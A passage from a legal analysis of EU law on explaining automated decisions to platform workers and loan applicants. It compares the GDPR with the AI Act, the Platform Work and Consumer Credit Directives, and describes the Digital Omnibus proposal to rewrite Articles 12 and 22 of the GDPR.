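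Uber's messages to the drivers in the Amsterdam cases would not have met this standard, because they mentioned no specific conduct. In the hypothetical case of the driver whose brother logged in on his phone, written reasons would have to mention the shared phone. The driver could then clear up the misunderstanding with the contact person, perhaps within a day, without first making an access request under the GDPR.

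The worker can also ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise and properly substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not specify a deadline, a standard for the reply or any of these remedies.

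Two weeks is still a long time for a driver who is suspended over a busy weekend. Article 10(5) may help the driver more, because it requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Where this rule applies, a platform can no longer argue that its contract with a driver makes it necessary to leave such decisions to software. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber had left some doubt about that argument. The platform can still use software to look for fraud, and a reviewer might approve whatever the software flags. But the reviewer must have written reasons ready when the suspension takes effect, which is difficult without looking at the driver's trips.

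The directive has two gaps that matter for drivers. Article 11 does not apply to people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, and platforms may argue that some self-employed drivers do. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons for suspending an account. The directive also covers only work performed in the EU, so it would not have helped most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases, who worked in Britain.

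### What workers' representatives can do

Article 11(2) of the Platform Work Directive expressly allows representatives, such as union officials, to act on a worker's behalf in asking the platform to review a decision, in accordance with national law or practice. Article 80 of the GDPR does not expressly let others challenge a decision with the company itself.

Article 9 also requires the platform to give representatives detailed information about all the relevant systems, independent of any individual case. This includes the main parameters and their relative importance, how a worker's data or behaviour influences decisions, and the grounds for closing an account. The platform must provide it before introducing or substantially changing a system, and whenever representatives ask. By their first working day, workers must get a concise version covering the systems that affect them directly,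 and they can ask for the detailed one.

This combines a system-level explanation for the union with a decision-level explanation for the driver. It suits disputes about how rides are matched well, because a union that knows how heavily the system weighs cancelled trips can object to that rule. The union can do so during the evaluation required by Article 10, in which the platform must assess the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act on it.

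Employees' representatives may bring in an expert of their choice to examine these systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Such funding would have made the Amsterdam drivers less dependent on donations and volunteers. Those who represent only self-employed drivers can use the rules on information and review as far as the protection of personal data is concerned, but they don't have the consultation rights that come with employment.

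If a dispute reaches a court, Article 19 lets representatives and other bodies with a legitimate interest take part on workers' behalf or to support them. The court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, subject to protective measures. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of the rules on automated systems, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover.

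### Refused loans and human intervention

The *Consumer Credit Directive* (Directive 2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, including very small loans and many "buy now, pay later" offers that the 2008 directive left out. Member states had to adopt implementing laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Germany's new scoring rule, section 37a, also took effect on 20 November 2026.

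A lender must assess whether a consumer is likely to repay before it grants credit. If this assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) gives the consumer a right to human intervention, which consists of three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance for the consumer to express her point of view
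- a review of the assessment and of the lender's decision on the loan.

The duty applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Under the directive, OQ could ask TeamBank for an explanation without first proving how strongly it had relied on her SCHUFA score.

When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that, along with her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The GDPR does not clearly require controllers to mention the right to contest, but borrowers can now learn of it from the refusal letter.

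The customer asks the lender for all this, but the lender may not know how a credit agency calculated her score. If the refusal is based on information from a credit database, the directive requires the lender to name the database and the categories of data it took into account. The customer then knows where to send her request under the GDPR. She may still need two explanations, one from the lender for its decision and one from the agency for the score.

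General information given before a consumer applies for credit can prevent some surprises. Mike describes a Swedish decision of March 2022, in which the data protection authority fined Klarna Bank for a privacy notice that listed only the types of data it used in credit decisions. The authority also expected Klarna to state which circumstances always lead to a refusal. A consumer who knows that a recent default always leads to a refusal can check her records before she applies. The new directive also gives her a right to an explanation of her own assessment, which she needs if no single fact decided the outcome.

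The directive sets no deadline for the review, and a review does not entitle the consumer to a loan. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer cannot overlook a poor result out of sympathy. The reviewer can, however, correct a mistaken entry, take account of new evidence such as savings, or find that the model misjudged the applicant.

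Some people in the earlier cases would still have to rely on the GDPR. CK in Vienna wanted a mobile phone contract, and contracts for continuing services that customers pay for as they use them are generally not consumer credit. Someone who loses a flat because of a poor score is not covered either.

Both directives depend on national legislation. If a country has missed the deadline for passing it, a driver or borrower generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the driver or borrower may be able to claim compensation from the state, but that would be a slow way to get an explanation.

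### How the rights differ

| | Articles 15 and 22 GDPR | Article 86 AI Act | Platform Work Directive | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Significant decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | Creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing |
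| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Facts, circumstances and reasons | The assessment, the logic and risks, and the effect on the decision |
| Timing | On request, normally within a month | On request, with no deadline | Without undue delay; written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect | On request, with no deadline |
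| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer | The platform | The lender |
| Link to a challenge | Right to contest under the contract and consent exceptions | None in the article itself | Review, with a reply within two weeks | Review of the assessment and the decision |
| Remedy | Complaint, court action, compensation and fines | Complaint to a market surveillance authority and national penalties | Correction or compensation, court action and GDPR-level fines | Out-of-court dispute resolution and national penalties |

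### Whether the new laws show that the GDPR lacked the right

Dirutigliano and Baldini describe Article 86 as a new and explicit right that distinguishes the AI Act from the GDPR. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR mainly give people rights to information rather than to a detailed explanation. One could infer that the legislators added the right in 2024 because it was missing in 2016. BEUC, however, says that the right "is not an innovation of the AI Act" because the GDPR already contained it. On that view, the newer laws only state more clearly what people were already entitled to.

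The first inference is weak because all three laws cover decisions that people take with the help of software, to which Article 22 does not apply. The legislators had good reason to add a right for these cases even if they believed that the GDPR already required explanations of solely automated decisions. They also acted before C-203/22, when scholars and national courts disagreed about Article 15. Legislators often write a rule down because they are unsure whether it already exists, so the new laws are weak evidence of what the GDPR required.

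BEUC could cite Article 86(3) in support of its own inference, because the clause allows for the possibility that a similar right exists elsewhere in EU law. The Parliament's draft had named Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 of the GDPR as provisions that the new right would not affect. But the final clause names no law, and the Consumer Credit Directive already contained an explicit right to an explanation when the EU adopted the AI Act. The clause would therefore make sense even if the GDPR required no explanations.

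The Consumer Credit Directive provides a better argument. It uses the GDPR's term "human intervention" and defines it as including an explanation. If the term meant the same in Article 22(3), the GDPR's list of safeguards would have included an explanation from the start. But the directive's definition also includes the consumer's right to express her point of view and to obtain a review, which Article 22(3) treats as separate from human intervention. The term therefore seems to have a wider meaning in the directive.

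The newer laws slightly support the view of Wachter and colleagues that Article 22(3) does not itself require an explanation. In both directives, legislators who wanted people to have an explanation as well as a review expressly provided for both. This is some evidence that a right to a review does not automatically include a right to reasons. It is not strong, because the words "at least" leave the list in Article 22(3) open, and the legislators of 2023 and 2024 had no authority to decide what their predecessors had meant.

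BEUC is right about solely automated decisions, but the support for its view comes from C-203/22, and the later laws add little. For partly automated decisions, those laws created a right to explanations that most people could not previously obtain under the GDPR.

Interpreting the newer laws in the light of C-203/22 is more useful than the reverse. BEUC takes this approach, arguing that "meaningful" in Article 86 of the AI Act should have the same sense as in the GDPR, so that people can use an explanation to exercise other rights. Recital 171 of the AI Act supports this by saying that the explanation should provide a basis for exercising those rights. An employer that sends a rejected candidate the mathematical formula behind her ranking would then fall short under Article 86, just as a credit agency that does the same falls short under Article 15 of the GDPR.

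## The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EU has since adopted the amendments to the AI Act, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The GDPR amendments would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and give controllers more grounds to refuse access requests. The right to contest would remain, but explanations could become harder to get, because the Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation comes from Article 15, and people exercise it by making an access request.

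### From a right to a list of conditions

Article 22(1) currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and paragraph 2 lists the exceptions. The Commission would merge the two paragraphs into a provision on when controllers may take such decisions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The Council of the EU, which has to agree on the final text with the European Parliament, prefers to keep the provision worded as a right. Its draft position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), shows how it would change the Commission's text.

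| | Present Article 22 | Commission proposal | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Controllers may take such decisions only in the listed cases | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, except in the listed cases |
| Contract | Allowed if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person | The same, even if a human could take the decision | Allowed if the automated processing is necessary for the contract; under recital 38, it can be necessary even if a human could decide |
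| Authorising law | Allowed if the law contains suitable safeguards | The same | The same |
| Consent | Allowed if explicit | The same | The same |
| Right to contest | In paragraph 3 | In paragraph 3, unchanged | In paragraph 2, with the same content |

The Commission's text still contains a prohibition, because it allows controllers to automate decisions in only three cases. One advantage over the present wording is that nobody could read the new text as a right that people must invoke, which is how a minority of scholars read Article 22(1) before the SCHUFA judgment.

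The new wording could still weaken the rule. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might interpret a list of permitted cases more broadly. A lender might also argue that an applicant could no longer sue over a breach of paragraph 1. Article 79 gives people a remedy in court if they think a controller has infringed their rights under the GDPR, and the paragraph would no longer mention a right. A court would probably reject this argument, since Article 22 would remain in the chapter on data subjects' rights, but the applicant would still have to answer it.

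The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, issued a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they want to keep the "prohibition in principle" that the Court recognised and to word Article 22 as a prohibition. The Council's draft does not use the word "prohibition", but it should have the same effect, because the Court has already interpreted the language of a right as a prohibition.

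### When a contract makes automation necessary

The Commission's change to the contract exception could matter more. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists, and a decision by an employee would often be one. The Commission would settle the question by adding that a solely automated decision can be necessary even if a human could have taken it.

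The Commission's stated reason for the proposal is legal certainty. If the possibility of a human decision ruled out automation, companies could hardly ever use the contract exception, because people can also make credit and hiring decisions. Businesses have welcomed the change.

How far the proposal would go depends on whether the automation must be necessary or only the decision itself. On the first, narrower reading, an online lender that receives 50,000 applications a day would still have to show that it needs software to handle them, but an applicant could not defeat that argument just by pointing out that an employee could have read hers. On the broader reading, the lender would only have to show that the decision is necessary for the contract. Every lender has to decide whether to grant a loan before granting it, so even one that receives ten applications a day could automate every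 refusal.

The Commission's text applies the necessity test to "that decision", which leaves room for the broad reading. The Council's draft applies it to the processing, which suits the narrow reading better. Under both versions of recital 38, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive. That comparison is only between automated solutions, so the lender would not have to consider using an employee.

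European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality (EDRi (2026)). AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to the move away from a general ban and sees no apparent need for the changes to the GDPR's protections (*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026)).

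Their concern is strongest where no other law requires human involvement in the decision. Under the Commission's text, Uber could have argued that closing fraudulent accounts was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if its staff could have checked each case first. For platform workers in the EU, however, the Platform Work Directive now requires a human to decide on suspensions and closures, regardless of any change to Article 22. SCHUFA would gain little from the change, since it has no contract with the people it scores. A mobile phone operator that refuses customers automatically would benefit more.

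### The right to contest

The Commission would not amend Article 22(3), which contains the right to contest. But that paragraph refers to the contract and consent exceptions in paragraph 2, and the Commission would move those exceptions to paragraph 1 without updating the reference. A court would surely read the reference as meaning paragraph 1, because otherwise nobody could use the right. The Council's draft avoids the problem by restating the safeguards, including the words "at least", in a new paragraph 2.

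Neither version adds a deadline for answering a challenge, a standard for the review or a duty to explain. Leaving an explanation out of the list of safeguards again would be weaker evidence against reading such a duty into Article 22 than the same omission was in 2016, because the legislators now know from C-203/22 that Article 15 already provides for an explanation.

A wider contract exception would nevertheless change what people can argue. At present, a borrower who is refused a loan may be able to argue, without knowing how the software works, that the lender was not allowed to leave the decision to it. If the lender can rely on the contract exception, she has to show that the decision itself was wrong. To do that, she needs the lender's reasons, which she has to request under Article 15.

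### Access requests for other purposes

Article 12(5) already lets a controller refuse requests, or charge a fee for them, if it can prove that they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission would extend this to access requests by people who abuse their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains. The controller would also need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive.

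In the Commission's examples, someone acts in bad faith by trying to provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation, or by offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The Commission argues that the standard of proof should be lower because abuse depends on the requester's conduct and intentions, which the controller knows little about. This is a fair point about people who make a business of access requests.

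But the proposed wording does not clearly require bad faith. It could mean that a request is abusive only if the person both acts abusively and has another purpose. A company could also read it to mean that another purpose alone makes the request abusive.

A driver who is dismissed after software flags his trips as fraudulent might ask the company for its data on those trips and an explanation of the decision, so that he can sue for unfair dismissal. Under the Commission's text, the company could reply that he is gathering evidence for an employment case rather than protecting his data. If he is also contesting the decision under Article 22(3), he has a good answer, because the Court held in C-203/22 that the main purpose of the explanation is to enable people to contest such decisions. His answer is weaker if he is no longer contesting the decision with the company and wants the information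 only for court.

A refused borrower might face the same problem. Suppose she suspects that the lender's software disadvantages people with foreign names and asks which of her data counted against her. The lender could say that she wants a loan or damages for discrimination, not data protection. But her complaint might turn out to be about a mistake in her records, which would plainly be a matter of data protection. She cannot know which complaint she has until she sees the explanation, so the lender would be judging her purpose before she could choose one.

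The Commission's recital 35 adds that people should make their requests as specific as possible, and that overly broad requests count as excessive. This would be difficult for a driver if the company has accused him of fraud without mentioning any particular trip. He can't name the suspicious trips because only the company knows which they are, and if he asks for all his trips, the company may call the request too broad. He would also need a broad request to compare his pay over several years, as the drivers working with WIE International did.

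Companies have little success with this defence under the present law, as the Amsterdam drivers' cases and the dental records case *FT v DW* show. An amendment could partly displace those rulings. Article 8 of the Charter also guarantees people access to their data, so the Court might interpret the new limit narrowly. But a driver would have to wait for the Court's ruling while his employment claim went ahead without the evidence.

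The Commission's proposal would largely preserve the duty to notify people of automated decisions. It would exempt some controllers from parts of Article 13 if the person probably already has the information. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) points out that this exemption does not apply to controllers that make automated decisions. A lender that uses software to refuse loans would still have to describe the system in its privacy notice.

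### Objections to the access limits

In their statement on the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the aim of clarifying when a request is abusive, but said the definition should not depend on whether the request has a purpose other than data protection. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that they preferred a test of evident intention to cause harm. This test would leave people free to use access requests for journalism, research, or political, economic or legal purposes. It would also cover the Commission's examples without affecting the driver or the borrower.

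noyb said that the authorities had questioned the need for restrictions on access, and called their opinion "another major blow" to the Commission (noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)). A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki reported in November 2026, concluded that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. It also examined the possible consequences because the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment.

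The Commission maintains that it does not intend to weaken protection or lower standards for fundamental rights, but employers could still use the wording against workers, whatever its intent. How often they would do so is hard to predict, since most access requests never reach a court. An impact assessment could have examined how many requests are really abusive and how many serve a dispute unrelated to extortion.

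The Council's draft largely follows the authorities. It replaces the test of other purposes with a requirement that the controller demonstrate an "abusive intention", much like the standard the Court set in C-416/23 for complaints to authorities. Under that test, the driver and the borrower should both get their explanations, because wanting evidence for a genuine claim is not abusive.

Some governments wanted controllers to need only reasonable grounds for suspecting abuse. The Presidency of the Council of the EU, which chairs the negotiations between governments, argued against this in *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026). It thought a lower burden of proof would affect people's ability to exercise their rights, go against recent case law and lead to more disputes over refusals.

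The Council's draft has its own risks. Its recital 35 gives the example of a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a lawsuit might say this of any request by its opponent. Requests made to find evidence should not count, because evidence helps the court decide the case, but the recital does not exclude them. The draft also does not limit the ground of abusive intention to access requests. Article 12(5) covers Articles 15 to 22, so a controller might try to use this ground to refuse to deal with someone who contests a decision.

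### The negotiations in December 2026

The Council moved away from the Commission's approach early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop both the restructuring of Article 22 and a narrower definition of personal data. The Presidency later said that simplification should not substantially revise the GDPR's core principles, and that the lack of an impact assessment had made the negotiations harder.

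Businesses wanted more. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. In FEDMA's statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (24 June 2026), companies urged the Council not to put speed before competitiveness. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Czech technology association AAVIT, governments had planned to agree on a position in June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time.

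Supporters can also point to the expected savings. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* gives an initial estimate of at least 5 billion euros by 2029. But the figure covers the whole proposal, including the reporting of security incidents, so it is poor evidence for the changes to Articles 12 and 22.

The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the present definition of personal data and makes it easier to train AI on sensitive data. White's summary does not mention Article 22, so the June draft is a good but uncertain guide to what the Council now wants for that article. Much of the public argument has also been about AI training. In its reaction to the October position,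 noyb accused governments of "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies (noyb's *AI* (2026)).

The European Parliament does not appear to have adopted its position yet, and final negotiations cannot begin until it does. Its committees on industry and on civil liberties are jointly responsible for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates MEPs on privacy. On 19 November 2026, a coalition that included LDH, the organisation behind the French drivers' complaint, urged legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for the sake of simplification (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)).

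The Parliament could back the Commission's text or the Council's position, or it could vote again, as it did in 2014, to make an explanation one of the mandatory safeguards for automated decisions. Since C-203/22, that safeguard would add little for people who know how to make an access request. But if controllers became able to refuse such requests more easily, a person contesting a decision could still demand the reasons under Article 22 itself.

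In March 2026 the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. Agreement on this package by then now looks very unlikely. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the current Article 12(5) still applies, and a company cannot refuse a driver's access request merely because he wants to use the answer in court.
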